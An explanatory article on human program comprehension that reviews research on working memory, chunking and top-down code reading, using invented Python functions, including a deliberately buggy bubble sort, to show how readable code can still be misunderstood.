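# The limits of human program comprehension and the gap between readable and understood code

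## What is the difference between readable code and understood code?

Source code is the text of a computer program. People can read its instructions, written in a language such as Java or Python, and other software turns them into operations that a computer carries out. Programmers measure source code in lines, since a line usually holds about one instruction. They group lines into functions (called methods in Java), which are named pieces of code that each do one job. They group functions into modules, which other parts of the program use through a defined boundary. A system's codebase is all of its source code. On many teams, a programmer changes the codebase by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it goes in.

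Program comprehension is the process of working out what source code does and why. The term also refers to how well someone has succeeded. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022), a survey of 95 experiments, gives estimates that comprehension takes up 30 to 70 percent of a programmer's working time.

A synthesized system is one whose code comes mostly or wholly from a machine. In one kind, a computer searches for programs by generating candidates, checking each against examples of the wanted behaviour and keeping those that pass. Some of these systems add library learning, turning recurring code into new named functions and building on them. In the other kind, a language-model agent writes the code. A language model is a system that has learned from large amounts of text and code to produce more of it, and an agent is software that lets such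 a model edit files, run the result and try again until the job looks finished. Both kinds can produce ordinary source code that a person can read.

Readability is a property of the text: code is readable if a competent programmer can follow it line by line. Code is understood if a particular person can now explain it, predict its behavior and safely change it for a stated purpose. Because understanding depends on the person, the task and the time as well as the code, it can be lost even if the text doesn't change.

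### Five plain lines

Take an invented function that a shop runs every evening to pay its suppliers:

```
def send_payments(payments):
    payments = sorted(payments, key=account_number)
    for payment in payments:
        send(payment)
        wait(0.3)
```

The code takes a list of payments, sorts them by account number, sends them one at a time and waits 0.3 seconds after each. A first-term programming student could follow it. If the shop has 10,000 payments to make, the waiting alone takes fifty minutes, and somebody might ask whether the last line can be removed.

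The code doesn't show why the pause is there. The bank may accept at most 200 messages a minute and discard the rest, in which case the pause keeps the shop within the limit, and deleting it would lose payments without any error message. Or a programmer may have added the pause years ago to watch the payments scroll past during a test, then forgotten about it. The five lines would be the same in either case. A comment beside the line would help, but it would only be somebody's claim about the bank, and it could go out of date.

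Whether someone understands this function depends on who they are and what they need to know. A bookkeeper who needs to know the order in which payments go out understands enough after one reading. The programmer who agreed the limit with the bank also understood the reason for the pause when she wrote it. A year later she may have forgotten it, or the bank may have cut the limit to 100 messages a minute, which would make what she remembers out of date.

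### A degree of success, judged by the task

Researchers studied program comprehension for decades without agreeing on what it means to understand a program. Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues (2022) noted this lack of agreement in *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*, a review of 187 publications on mental models, which are people's internal accounts of how a program works and their means of predicting and explaining what it will do. In *Source Code Comprehension*, Wyrich (2023) proposed defining comprehension as a person's "intentional act and degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code".

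The word "degree" makes comprehension a spectrum, so a researcher who records only "understood" or "not understood" loses information. Wyrich judges the degree by comparing a person's mental model with reality in terms of that person's goals. Those goals do not always require a complete model. Someone hunting for one bug and someone who must grasp the code in detail will build different models, and each may be right for its job. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) adopts this task-relative reading and lists ordinary reasons why people understand less than a task requires: the system is new to them, someone else wrote that part, or they once knew it and have forgotten.

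Wyrich distinguishes at least three sides of "meaning": what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. A reader can see what the payment function does from its code. The requirement that it pay every supplier exactly once belongs in a specification, a separate statement of what the program must do, if anyone wrote one. The intention behind the 0.3 is known only to the person who typed it, if anyone knows it at all.

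Wyrich also distinguishes comprehension, which a person achieves, from comprehensibility, which is a quality of code, and separates both from readability, which is how easily people can read the code. He cites evidence that readability and comprehensibility do not necessarily go together. Code is understood, as defined above, only when a person comprehends it well enough for the purpose at hand, so a good position on Wyrich's spectrum is not enough. If the purpose is to change the code, the person must understand it well enough to do so safely.

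But researchers can't observe a mental model directly. Comprehension is a latent variable, which they have to infer from things they can observe, as psychologists do with intelligence. In *Apples, Oranges, and Software Engineering*, Wyrich, Muñoz Barón and Bogner (2024) describe how they planned to pool about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code from ten earlier studies, to test whether an automatic score of understandability agreed with human results. Late in the work they noticed how differently the studies had measured comprehension. Some had timed people working out a return value, some had marked answers to questions, and some had measured brain activity in a scanner. They decided against pooling and split their question into five, one for each type of measure, and found that the answer depended on the measure.

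Wyrich adds that the few studies comparing common measures have mostly found that the measures do not correlate with one another. Some of the measures may be poor, or "understanding code" may cover several abilities that vary independently. The existing data cannot separate these two explanations.

### What the usual measures can miss

Early researchers often tested recall. In *Program Comprehension*, Siegmund describes an experiment in which Shneiderman compared how well people remembered a program when its statements were in working order and when they were scrambled. People recalled the working version better, and the difference was larger for those with more experience. So understanding helps memory, but a person can recite code without knowing what it is for. Wyrich and colleagues object that someone who cannot reproduce the exact lines may still know quite well what they do.

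A more direct test is to give people a function and an input and ask them to predict the output. This test has done well in the most careful comparison of measures so far. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) asked five experienced software engineers to rank eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand. Over three rounds, the engineers read one another's anonymous reasons and revised their rankings. Then 44 students worked through the same methods while the researchers recorded 14 measures. The researchers compared the orderings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The time students took to predict an output had a correlation of 0.86 with the engineers' ranking.

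Questions about the form of the text did far worse. One asked whether a certain name appears in a conditional expression (roughly, an "if" test), which a student can answer by finding the name on the screen. The figures for such questions were −0.37 for accuracy and −0.21 for answering time. With only eight methods, neither is reliably different from zero, so the study found no sign of a useful relation. That result is still informative, because these questions test little more than whether a student can read the code.

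Output prediction is also an imperfect test of understanding, because a person can trace a function patiently and correctly without seeing what it is for. Someone could work out what the payment function will do with three payments while knowing nothing about the bank. The correlation of 0.86 is about the relative difficulty of the methods, so it does not establish that a given student who answered understood the method.

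Some researchers plant faults in code and ask people to find them. Oertel and colleagues analysed 35 participants who looked for small errors, such as a plus turned into a minus or a count off by one, in code they had written themselves, code they had produced with a language model and code they had never seen. Someone reading unfamiliar code has to trace it and check it against the task description, while someone reading their own code can also notice that a line is not what they remember writing. Two people can therefore find the same number of faults using quite different knowledge. This kind of test also covers only planted faults, which have to be ones that a participant has some means of recognising. If somebody deleted the pause from the payment function, nothing in the remaining code would show a newcomer that it was missing.

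Asking programmers to change code is the comprehension test closest to their daily work. Wyrich and colleagues doubt it as a measure because fixing or extending code also involves problem solving, and the score cannot separate the two. Coding assistants add to this difficulty. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants worked in an existing codebase with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes code on request. The researchers scored the work by the number of automated tests it passed and measured comprehension separately, with eight questions. As Oertel and colleagues summarise the result, Copilot raised task performance among 15 participants but did not improve their comprehension. The questions could not show whether a participant who knew where the change belonged had found the place alone or learned it from Copilot.

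Another way to gauge understanding is to ask people. Wyrich opens his paper with an invented museum visitor who looks at a framed printout of code for half a minute, says he understands it and moves on. Real ratings are more informative. In the study by Arvan and colleagues, students' ratings of how hard each method was scored 0.50 against the engineers' ranking. Still, people may not perform best on the code they prefer to read. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 beginners on small programs in two versions, one with a step moved into its own named method and one with everything in a single block. It also surveyed 58 other beginners, many of whom preferred the separate method as more readable and easier to reuse. In the test, the separate method cut the time spent on the relevant lines by 70 percent or more in two tasks, but more than doubled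 it for some of the simplest programs, such as one that computes the area of a square. This shows that a popular preference is weak evidence about performance, though not that anyone misjudged their own understanding, since the people surveyed were not the people tested.

None of these measures is as well established as the standard intelligence tests. *Code Comprehension Confounders* (2021), which relied on correct answers to questions, acknowledged that no validated measure of code comprehension existed and that correctness alone probably misses part of comprehension. Two years later, Wyrich was still calling for validated tests.

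### Forty years of short programs

Wyrich and colleagues collected 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. In 67 of them, researchers studied what makes comprehension better or worse, often focusing on names, comments, code structure and the reader's experience. In the other 28, they looked for things that vary with comprehension, such as eye movements or brain activity. None of the experiments examined the effects of understanding code or failing to understand it.

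Answering comprehension questions was the most common task (33 experiments), followed by predicting output (26) and summarising the code (22). Only seven experiments asked people to find a bug, and three asked them to extend the code. The median experiment had 34 participants. Slightly more than half used only students, and about one in ten used only professionals.

The code was also short. Wyrich and colleagues mention one experiment with programs of 3 to 24 lines, another that aimed for 30 to 70, and a third whose researchers thought 50 to 100 ideal. In five cases the researchers chose code small enough to avoid much scrolling. In 38 experiments they wrote at least some of the code themselves, while only three experiments used proprietary code from industry. The code in the 2026 study by Arvan and colleagues is still short, with eight methods of 18 to 22 lines each. Short code makes sense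 because a session lasts an hour or so, and longer programs differ from each other in more ways than an experimenter can control.

Wyrich and colleagues deliberately limited their survey to experiments in which people build their understanding from the lines of code they are given, so it leaves out some research on larger systems. Siegmund mentions one such study, in which von Mayrhauser and Vans had developers think aloud while maintaining a system of more than 40,000 lines. That is about 4% of the length of a million-line system, compared with 0.01% for a 100-line program.

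Code used in experiments can differ from working software in being self-contained, as well as in size. Researchers explicitly wanted self-contained code in 19 of the 95 experiments, and Arvan and colleagues accepted only methods that used no types beyond Java's standard ones. This is sensible because participants then do not need to know the project, but it also excludes cases like the payment example, where the deciding fact lies outside the text. The experiments are good evidence about how people work out what code means when the text contains everything they need, but much weaker evidence about what happens when it does not.

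### From inspecting to knowing

A synthesized system can consist of ordinary source code, which people can inspect. Whether they can therefore know what a system of a million lines does depends on several unstated premises.

1. The code that people can open contains everything that settles the system's behaviour. Nothing decisive sits in a settings file, in the data or in another company's rules.
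2. A reader who can follow every line can work out from the lines what they are for.
3. Understanding adds up, so that someone who understands each function and each module also understands what they do together.
4. Somebody has the time and attention to read all of it, before it changes, without overlooking much that matters.
5. Knowledge that is spread over many heads counts. If one person knows the payments module and another knows the login module, then "people" know the system, even if no single person does.
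6. Knowing what the system does is the same achievement for every purpose, so that whoever knows enough to use it also knows enough to change it or to vouch for its safety.

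## How much of a program can a person hold in mind at once?

Someone who understands each function in a program still has to work out what the functions do together, which requires keeping facts about several of them in mind at once. They hold these facts in working memory, the small, short-lived store people use to combine information while thinking. Long-term memory can keep a great deal for years, so a programmer may know thousands of facts about a system she helped write, but she can think about only a few of them at a time.

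### Seven or four

The most famous estimate is about seven items. It comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which reviewed experiments in which people were given a list once and repeated it back. In Hayes's experiment, people remembered about nine binary digits, which carry one bit of information each (one bit settles one yes-or-no question), and about five words drawn from a list of 1,000, which carry about 10 bits each. The information per item rose tenfold, but the number of items people could repeat fell by less than half. Miller had expected the total amount of information to set the limit, so that someone who could remember seven random decimal digits, at about 3.3 bits each, could remember only two or three of those words.

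Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a limited number of chunks. A chunk is several pieces of information that a person has learned to treat as one unit. A short English word is one chunk to an English speaker, although it contains several sounds.

If the number of chunks is roughly fixed, people can remember more by making each chunk bigger. Miller describes a demonstration in which Smith taught 20 people to rename groups of binary digits. For example, the string 101000100111001110 is twice as long as most people can repeat. If each group of three digits is replaced by a number from 0 to 7, so that 000 becomes 0, 001 becomes 1 and so on, the string becomes 504716, which is easy to remember and convert back. After five or ten minutes with such a scheme, everyone could remember longer binary strings than before. The gain was smaller than Smith and Miller had expected, though, seemingly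 because people had learned the code but were not yet fluent in it.

Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the real limit is three to five chunks, with an average of about four. One of his examples is the string "fbicbsibmirs". Someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS can repeat all twelve letters by remembering four chunks, but a researcher who counted letters would record a capacity of twelve. Cowan thinks a milder version of this happens in ordinary memory tests, where people have time to group the items or repeat them silently. He therefore relied on experiments that make this difficult, for example by flashing up more items than anyone has time to group, or by having participants say one word over and over while the list is presented. Recall falls from roughly seven items to about four when people are prevented from grouping and rehearsing.

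Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) tested part of this explanation in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*. Participants looked at a set of colored squares and then judged whether one had changed color. Capacity estimates were higher when the squares were shown for five seconds than for about an eighth of a second, which suggests that people used the extra time to regroup them. A different task, in which people pressed a key for each feature they had noticed in a figure, gave an estimate one unit higher than the brief squares did. Morra and colleagues suggest that remembering the procedure for the squares task takes up one unit, leaving less room for the squares. Other psychologists reject the idea of a fixed number. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes their alternative, in which people can store any number of items but store each one less precisely as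 the number grows.

The memory limits of seven and four items are not measurements of how much of a program people can hold in mind while reading. Cowan deliberately excluded tasks in which the material stays visible while people answer, and tasks in which they have to store intermediate results. People reading code can usually see the text, which makes the job easier than a memory test, but they also have to remember intermediate results, which makes it harder. Measuring their capacity for code therefore requires experiments with code.

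### Values attached to the wrong names

*The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) reports four experiments on tracing, which means working through a program by hand on a particular input. Much of the work is keeping track of variables, the names a program attaches to values. The researchers recruited 15 people for each experiment from an online marketplace for small paid jobs, checked that they could trace simple Python, and told them not to write anything down.

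The participants in the first experiment saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, then had to give the value for each name in a random order. On average they got 6.5 right when the names were single letters and 7.2 when the names were nouns such as "cave" or "tax", a difference that could easily be chance. Scores varied widely, and five of the 15 participants averaged nine or more with both kinds of name. The overall average of about seven is close to Miller's figure, which fits Cowan's account, since nothing stopped people from rehearsing or grouping the pairs.

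In the second experiment, people also had to do simple arithmetic. They saw one line of an eleven-line program at a time, such as "x = 3 + 4", then "t = x - 1", then "b = t + x". After they typed the new variable's value, the next line replaced the current one. Each trial ended at the first mistake. On average people reached about line 8, which Crichton and colleagues convert into a capacity of 5.9 variables. This was not significantly lower than in the first experiment, so they found no evidence that doing simple arithmetic reduces the number of variables people can remember.

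Crichton and colleagues counted 53 of the 101 mistakes as substitutions of one variable's value for another's, and the other 48 as bad arithmetic. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, someone who answers 1 for x − b has probably used the value of t instead of b. The median arithmetic mistake came between lines 3 and 4, and the median substitution at line 7. This way of classifying mistakes may overcount late substitutions, because with six or seven values to choose from, an arithmetic mistake is more likely to match the result of a swap by chance.

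Still, Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found a similar pattern with lists of words, where arithmetic mistakes weren't possible. As the lists got longer, people made more errors, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely by giving one that hadn't been on it. Oberauer argues that people run short of bindings, the temporary links that record which item goes where, before they lose the items themselves.

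Readers who mistake t's value for b's have no particular reason to look it up, as they would if they knew they had forgotten it.

In the third experiment, participants could see the whole program, but the software blurred the right-hand side of every line except the one under the mouse pointer. This let the researchers follow where people looked. Consider a program like this one:

```
x = 8
q = 3 + x
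r = 6
print(x - q + r)
```

Some people start at the top and work out each value in turn (8, then 11, then 6), so they have all three ready when they reach the last line. Crichton and colleagues call this linear tracing. Others start at the last line, see that they need x, q and r, and look for them, which the researchers call on-demand tracing. Linear readers have to remember values, while on-demand readers have to remember a half-finished sum and how to get back to it. Participants traced on demand in 55 percent of trials, and nine of the 12 whose data the researchers kept used the same method at least 70 percent of the time.

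On-demand readers went back to each line 1.37 more times on average than linear readers. Crichton and colleagues treat these returns as signs of forgetting and conclude that on-demand tracing is harder on memory. That's plausible, but some of the returns may have been deliberate. An on-demand reader has to go back to an unfinished sum eventually, and has little reason to memorise it first when they can see the text again by moving the mouse.

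The fourth experiment split the program into functions and showed one function at a time, with a row of buttons for moving between them. The researchers found no significant difference in returns between the two methods. They had expected most people to begin with the function that gives the final answer, but in 54 percent of trials people began somewhere else. Many seemed to click through the functions, remember what they could and put an answer together at the end. The screen didn't show which functions used which, so people had to work that out themselves before they could proceed in a sensible order.

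The programs in all four experiments were simpler than ordinary code. Every value was a whole number, no variable changed once it had a value, and there were no loops or "if" tests. Crichton and colleagues also ran an automatic check on Python's standard library, the code that comes with the language, and found functions with as many as 18 variables in use at the same point, far more than most of their participants could have held in mind as separate variable-value pairs. But the programs in the experiments were random sums with no purpose, while the 18 variables in the library presumably served a purpose, which gives a reader some chance of grouping them.

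### A loop with four changing variables

A loop is a piece of code that a computer repeats. This invented function takes a list of numbers and goes through it one item at a time:

```
def f(a):
    m = a[0]
    p = 0
    for i in range(len(a)):
        x = a[i]
        if x > m:
            m = x
            p = i
    return m, p
```

Python counts positions from zero, so `a[0]` is the first item in the list. The variable `i` runs through the positions and `x` is the item at the current one. If `x` is greater than `m`, the function copies `x` into `m` and copies the position into `p`. With the list 4, 9, 2, 11, the four variables have these values at the end of each pass:

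| Pass | i | x | m | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 11 | 3 |

The function returns 11 and 3. Someone tracing it without paper has to remember four pairs of names and values, the current line, and, during each pass, the result of the comparison until they have acted on it. That makes about six things, or more if they can't see the list. In the third pass, `i` and `x` are both 2, one as a position and the other as an item, which makes them easy to swap, the kind of error that Crichton and colleagues counted. The reader also has to discard old values as the variables change. The experiments above did not test that, so they don't show how often a person would get this loop wrong.

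An experienced programmer would probably not trace the loop. She would recognize it as a running maximum, a standard way to find the largest item in a list by keeping the largest one so far. She could then hold the loop in mind as one chunk, reading `m` as "the largest so far" and `p` as "where it was", and ignoring `i` and `x`. To say what it returns for a list of forty numbers, she would only have to look for the biggest. She would also know what the loop does for any list, while the table covers only one.

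But a reader who takes in the loop as a single chunk can easily mistake a different loop for the one she knows, because the chunk doesn't include every detail. If the second line were `m = 0` instead of `m = a[0]`, the function would still look like a running maximum, and it would give the right answer for any list with a positive number in it. For the list −5, −2, it would return 0, which isn't in the list. If the test were `x >= m` instead of `x > m`, the function would still find the largest value, but if two items tied for largest, it would return the position of the last one instead of the first.

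### What programmers remember

Shneiderman's recall experiment, in which experience helped people more with an orderly program than with a shuffled one, is evidence that programmers store code in chunks. Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, report that the 79 participants ranged from non-programmers to experienced professionals, and that each program had about 20 lines. The non-programmers did about equally badly on both programs. The professionals also did badly on the shuffled program but excelled on the orderly one. If they simply had better memories, they should have done well on both. The two listings came from different programs, so the comparison is imperfect, but that wouldn't explain why only people with experience gained from the order.

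The more advanced programmers also made mistakes that didn't change what the program did, by reordering some statements or renaming a variable everywhere it appeared. Some said they had remembered a stretch of code by realising that it tested a value and then added to some totals. They seem to have remembered what the code did and then written new code to do it. That is a good way to remember a program, but someone who rebuilds code from its purpose may well write the usual version, with `m = a[0]` on the second line even if the original had something else there. The recall experiment didn't test for this.

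Shneiderman and Mayer thought that sensible divisions in code would make chunking easier, but their evidence is mixed. In one experiment, 30 students took a comprehension test on a program of 50 to 65 lines, depending on the version. Average scores out of 100 were 89.5 for students whose version was divided into parts with clear jobs, 77.3 for those with an undivided version, and 67.9 for those whose version was divided into parts without clear jobs. This is the order we would expect from chunking, but with ten students in each group, the differences did not reach statistical significance. Among 39 students of another programming language, those with the sensibly divided version scored lowest, at 47.8, compared with 60.8 for the undivided version and 57.8 for the badly divided one. These differences were not significant either. Shneiderman and Mayer attributed this result to a course that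 had neglected subroutines (a kind of function). They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the scores.

An experiment on comments gave a clearer result. Sixty students made three changes to a 26-line program and then wrote down as much of it as they could remember. Half had a version that opened with a five-line comment describing the program at a high level, and the other half had one with comments throughout, each describing the next line or two. The students with the single opening comment were significantly better at remembering the program and at making the two harder changes. Shneiderman and Mayer argue that a general description helps readers group lines into chunks, while a comment that restates one line gives them more to read without helping them group it.

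They also suggest that readers join small chunks into larger ones until they understand the entire program. This is a reasonable account of how someone might come to understand 26 lines, and it might also work for a much longer program, since each layer of chunks could stand for more code than the one below. But each layer would leave out details, as "running maximum" leaves out the starting value, and these experiments are too small to show how many layers a person can build before the omissions matter.

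### Where the brain does the work

People take in spoken language quickly and with little effort, using brain regions that do little else. If people also had regions like that for code, we might learn little about how they understand it from experiments with lists of digits and words. Two groups of researchers have used scans of brain activity to look for such regions.

Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned the brains of 24 people reading short pieces of Python and 19 reading ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. Participants predicted what each program would do. They also solved problems with the same content in ordinary English, so the researchers could separate reading code from other work, such as doing the arithmetic the code describes. Code produced a strong response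 in the multiple demand system, a set of regions at the front and top of the brain that is active during many kinds of difficult task. The researchers had located this system in each person with a working memory test that involved memorising the positions of squares. The language regions responded weakly to Python, and no more to ScratchJr than to made-up words. No region within the multiple demand system responded specifically to code.

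The Python group averaged only about six years' programming experience, and Ivanova and colleagues allow that specialised regions might develop later. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned 15 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience, comparing real Python functions with scrambled ones. The activity was again mostly outside the language regions. It overlapped most with activity during formal logic problems, of the form "if both X and Z then not Y". It overlapped much less with activity during a simple test of concentration, about as little as with language. "General reasoning" is therefore a fair description of what these regions do only if it means something like working with symbols and rules, rather than doing any task that requires concentration.

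Both studies give a reason to expect the ordinary limits of working memory to apply to code, since people appear to read it with the same parts of the brain that they use for other deliberate reasoning. Neither study measured how much people could hold in mind, however. Scans show where brain activity rises, and the programs were very short.

### Screens, notes and debuggers

Programmers rarely work under the conditions of these experiments. They have the code on a screen, a notepad beside it, and debuggers, which pause a running program and show the current values of its variables. Speicher and Chandrasekar (2025), in *Theoretical basis for code presentation*, discuss such aids as examples of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce mental work. They point out that blind developers often can't use the panel where a debugger lists values, and so must remember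 the values or track them some other way. They argue that this is one reason debugging is harder for blind developers. If so, the panel must save sighted developers a good deal of effort. Crichton and colleagues agree that many of their results would have been very different if participants could have used pen and paper.

A person with a debugger doesn't need to hold four values in mind to get through the loop above, because the debugger will produce the whole table. To understand the function, they still have to notice that `m` never goes down, compare it with all the values of `x` so far, and see that it always equals the largest. Those comparisons happen in working memory, even when the numbers are on a screen. The person also has to satisfy themselves that the same thing would happen with any other list, which the table can't show. Crichton and colleagues expect, but did not test, that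 this more abstract kind of tracing, where a reader keeps track of facts such as "x is greater than zero" instead of actual values, is even harder on memory than tracing with numbers.

The shop's payment function, with its pause of 0.3 seconds after each payment, shows the same thing with facts from outside the code. Suppose the bank does accept at most 200 messages a minute. The pause is on the screen, but the limit may be in a note or an old email. To connect them, someone has to think of both at once and work out that 200 pauses of 0.3 seconds take 60 seconds, so the shop can't send more than 200 payments in a minute. Now suppose the shop gets busier and somebody runs two copies of the function side by side. Each copy still keeps to 200 a minute, but together they can send up to 400. Nothing on the screen is wrong or missing, but the person making the change has to think of a third fact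 along with the other two, and may have no reason to. This is even harder when the facts are in different files.

Notes can help with this too, because people can write down conclusions as well as facts. Once someone has done the sum, they can write "this pause keeps us under the bank's limit" next to the line, and the next reader gets the result as a single chunk. Mathematicians work through proofs far too long to hold in mind in much the same way. They prove one step, write it down and rely on it in the next. Working memory therefore limits how much people can combine in one step, not the size of the programs they can understand, though a larger program takes more steps and so more time.

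Each step also relies on the ones before it. A reader who accepts the note about the pause doesn't have to think about the bank, which is the purpose of the note. But notes go out of date, and to check this one she would have to go back to the facts behind it and redo the calculation.

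## How do readers recognise what code does without reading every line?

A reader who has seen many loops that compute a running maximum recognises the next one without tracing it. She can often guess what a whole file does before reading it. If the file is called `payroll.py`, she expects hours, rates of pay and tax. She then reads to check her guess, which usually takes much less time than working out what the file does from its statements.

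### Two directions of reading

In bottom-up comprehension, a reader starts with the statements and groups them into larger and larger units of meaning, a process called chunking, until she can say what the program is for. Siegmund gives the example of a reader who discovers that several methods together sort the entries of a database, and from then on thinks of them as one unit. Later she finds other methods that insert and delete entries, and joins both groups into a larger unit that manipulates the database.

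In top-down comprehension, a reader guesses the program's purpose and checks the guess against the code. The reader needs some knowledge of the program's domain, such as payroll or banking. Siegmund describes an experiment in which Shaft and Vessey had programmers think aloud while trying to understand a program. Those who knew the domain stated hypotheses about the program, while those who didn't drew inferences from what they read. Siegmund adds that programmers mostly read top-down where they can, because it is more efficient than reading statement by statement.

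The best-known theory of top-down reading comes from Brooks, who published it in 1983. As O'Brien (2003), in *Software Comprehension*, describes it, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The reader forms a vague hypothesis about what the whole program does, often from its name alone.
2. She derives narrower hypotheses from it. A payroll program has to work out tax, for example, so some part of it probably looks up tax rates. Her reason for reading decides which hypothesis she pursues.
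3. She keeps narrowing until she has a hypothesis specific enough to compare with visible details in the code.
4. She searches the code for beacons, which are features that typically indicate a certain structure or operation.
5. If she finds them, she accepts the hypothesis, and the beacons may suggest further ones. If she doesn't, she revises the hypothesis or gives it up.

A reader who works this way can skip any line irrelevant to her current hypothesis. She also accepts a hypothesis once she finds typical signs that it is true, even though those signs don't prove it.

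Some support for Brooks comes from programmers' accounts of their own work. In *Analysis of experiences with modifying computer programs*, Lakhotia (1993) reviewed changes he had made to large programs written by other people. He concluded that Brooks's cycle explained both how he had worked and why his students had performed differently. This is one programmer's judgment of his own thinking, but it concerns large, real programs, which experiments rarely use.

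Koenemann and Robertson (1991) describe an earlier study in which Littman and colleagues found two equally common strategies for reading code. Systematic readers traced the flow of data and control between the parts of a program before they changed anything. As-needed readers looked for the part they had to change and studied only that. Koenemann and Robertson found that their own experts read as needed, and went through code bottom-up only when it was directly relevant or when their hypotheses failed. Program size may affect the choice. Littman's program had 250 lines, which a person can read systematically in an afternoon. That is about the length of a single class (one building block of a Java program) today, according to Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*.

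Letovsky called programmers "opportunistic processors" because they switch direction whenever a new clue makes it worthwhile. He classified their conjectures by whether they concern why something is there, how it works or what it is. A reader of the shop's payment function might wonder why it pauses, how it sorts the payments, or what `account_number` is. O'Brien explains that readers hold each conjecture with a degree of certainty, from a pure guess to complete confidence, and that this affects whether they later revise it. A reader who feels certain of an early guess may therefore keep it despite evidence that would have led them to revise a tentative one.

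### The text and the situation

In Pennington's theory, a reader builds two mental models of a program. The program model covers the text: which statements run in which order, what repeats, and what happens only under some condition. The situation model covers the things in the world that the program is about, such as suppliers, accounts and banks. Fekete and Porkoláb (2020), in *A comprehensive review on software comprehension models*, explain that in this theory readers build the program model first and keep refining it while they build the situation model.

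*Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) includes evidence from a memory test, which Siegmund summarises. People studied some code, then saw statements one at a time and decided whether each had been in it. They responded faster when the previous statement was related. If related statements help people recall each other, they are probably stored close together in memory, so researchers can use response times to infer how a reader has organised a program.

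After reading the payment function once, a competent programmer has a complete program model of its five lines, but her situation model may still lack the bank's limit. O'Brien notes that building a situation model requires domain knowledge.

These theories are more compatible than they look. Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995) compared six of them in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, and their own model combines top-down reading with both of Pennington's models.

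### A sorting routine at a glance

Suppose a programmer is working on a shop's accounts and comes across this invented function:

```
def sort_amounts(a):
    n = len(a)
    for i in range(n - 1):
        for j in range(n - 2 - i):
            if a[j] > a[j + 1]:
                temp = a[j]
                a[j] = a[j + 1]
                a[j + 1] = temp
    return a
```

From the function's name, she hypothesises that it sorts a list of amounts. Many sorting methods compare items and swap those in the wrong order, so she looks for a swap. She finds one in the three lines with `temp`, which save one item, copy its neighbour over it, and put the saved item where the neighbour was. Maletic uses a swap like this as his example of a beacon in his lecture slides, *Mental Models for Program Understanding*. The line above the swap compares two neighbours, and the comparison and swap are both inside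 a loop within another loop. She recognises this as bubble sort, a method many beginners learn, which goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order.

She has now confirmed her hypothesis from the name, the swap, the comparison and the general shape. She has little reason to work out where `i` and `j` stop, since bubble sorts always have some such arithmetic there. If she moves on, she may well believe the following without having checked it:

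| Belief | What the code does |
|---|---|
| The function puts smaller amounts before larger ones | True only of the items it reaches, where it swaps two neighbors if the left one is larger |
| Every amount takes part | False, because the inner loop stops one pair too early and never reaches the last item |
| The original list stays as it was | False, because the function rearranges the list it receives |

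The second belief is false because the inner loop uses `n - 2 - i` where it should use `n - 1 - i`. Given 40, 10, 30, 20, the function returns 10, 30, 40, 20. If the last amount is the largest, the result is correct, so a quick test could easily miss the mistake. Whether she holds the third belief depends on her habits. The payment function used Python's `sorted`, which makes a new list, and someone used to that might expect this function to make one too.

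The swap in this function correctly suggests sorting, since the function does sort most of the list. A false beacon is a feature that suggests a structure or purpose the code doesn't have. For example, a function that shuffles customers' names for a prize draw also swaps items inside a loop. If it were named `arrange`, a reader who stopped at the swap could mistake it for a sort.

A bottom-up reader would probably catch the 2 by trying a short list, writing down the values of `j`, and seeing that the function never compares the last pair. That might take her several minutes, while her colleague thinks ten seconds were enough to understand the function.

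### Programs that break the usual pattern

Bubble sort is a programming plan, a stereotyped fragment of code that experienced programmers know. A simpler plan is the running total, which starts at zero and adds one value at a time. In *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)*, Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold tested what happens when a program does a familiar job without the familiar plans.

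Both versions of their program read numbers until they met 99999, then correctly printed the average of the numbers before it. In the conventional version, the total and the count started at zero, and an "if" test kept the 99999 out of both. The unconventional version had no such test, so it included the 99999 in both and made up for this by starting the total at −99999 and the count at −1.

Soloway and colleagues removed the line that set the starting count from conventional and unconventional versions of a program. They asked programmers to fill it in without telling them what the program was for. In the conventional version, 37 of 47 people wrote the correct line, compared with 3 of 44 in the unconventional version. The participants were advanced students rather than veterans, and all had at least two semesters of programming.

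Habit doesn't explain all of that gap, because the unconventional version would be harder for anyone. To answer correctly, a reader has to notice that the loop counts one number too many and then work out how to cancel it. But the line just above the blank set the total to −99999, which was a clear sign that something was unusual. Soloway and colleagues don't list the wrong answers, but I expect most people wrote zero, the standard starting value.

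The response times suggest that most people didn't notice a problem, perhaps because they assumed the code contained the usual line. Those who answered wrongly took 2.4 minutes on average, close to the 2.3 minutes of people who answered the conventional version correctly. The three who got the unconventional version right averaged almost four minutes, but three people are too few for a reliable average, and nobody reported how confident they felt.

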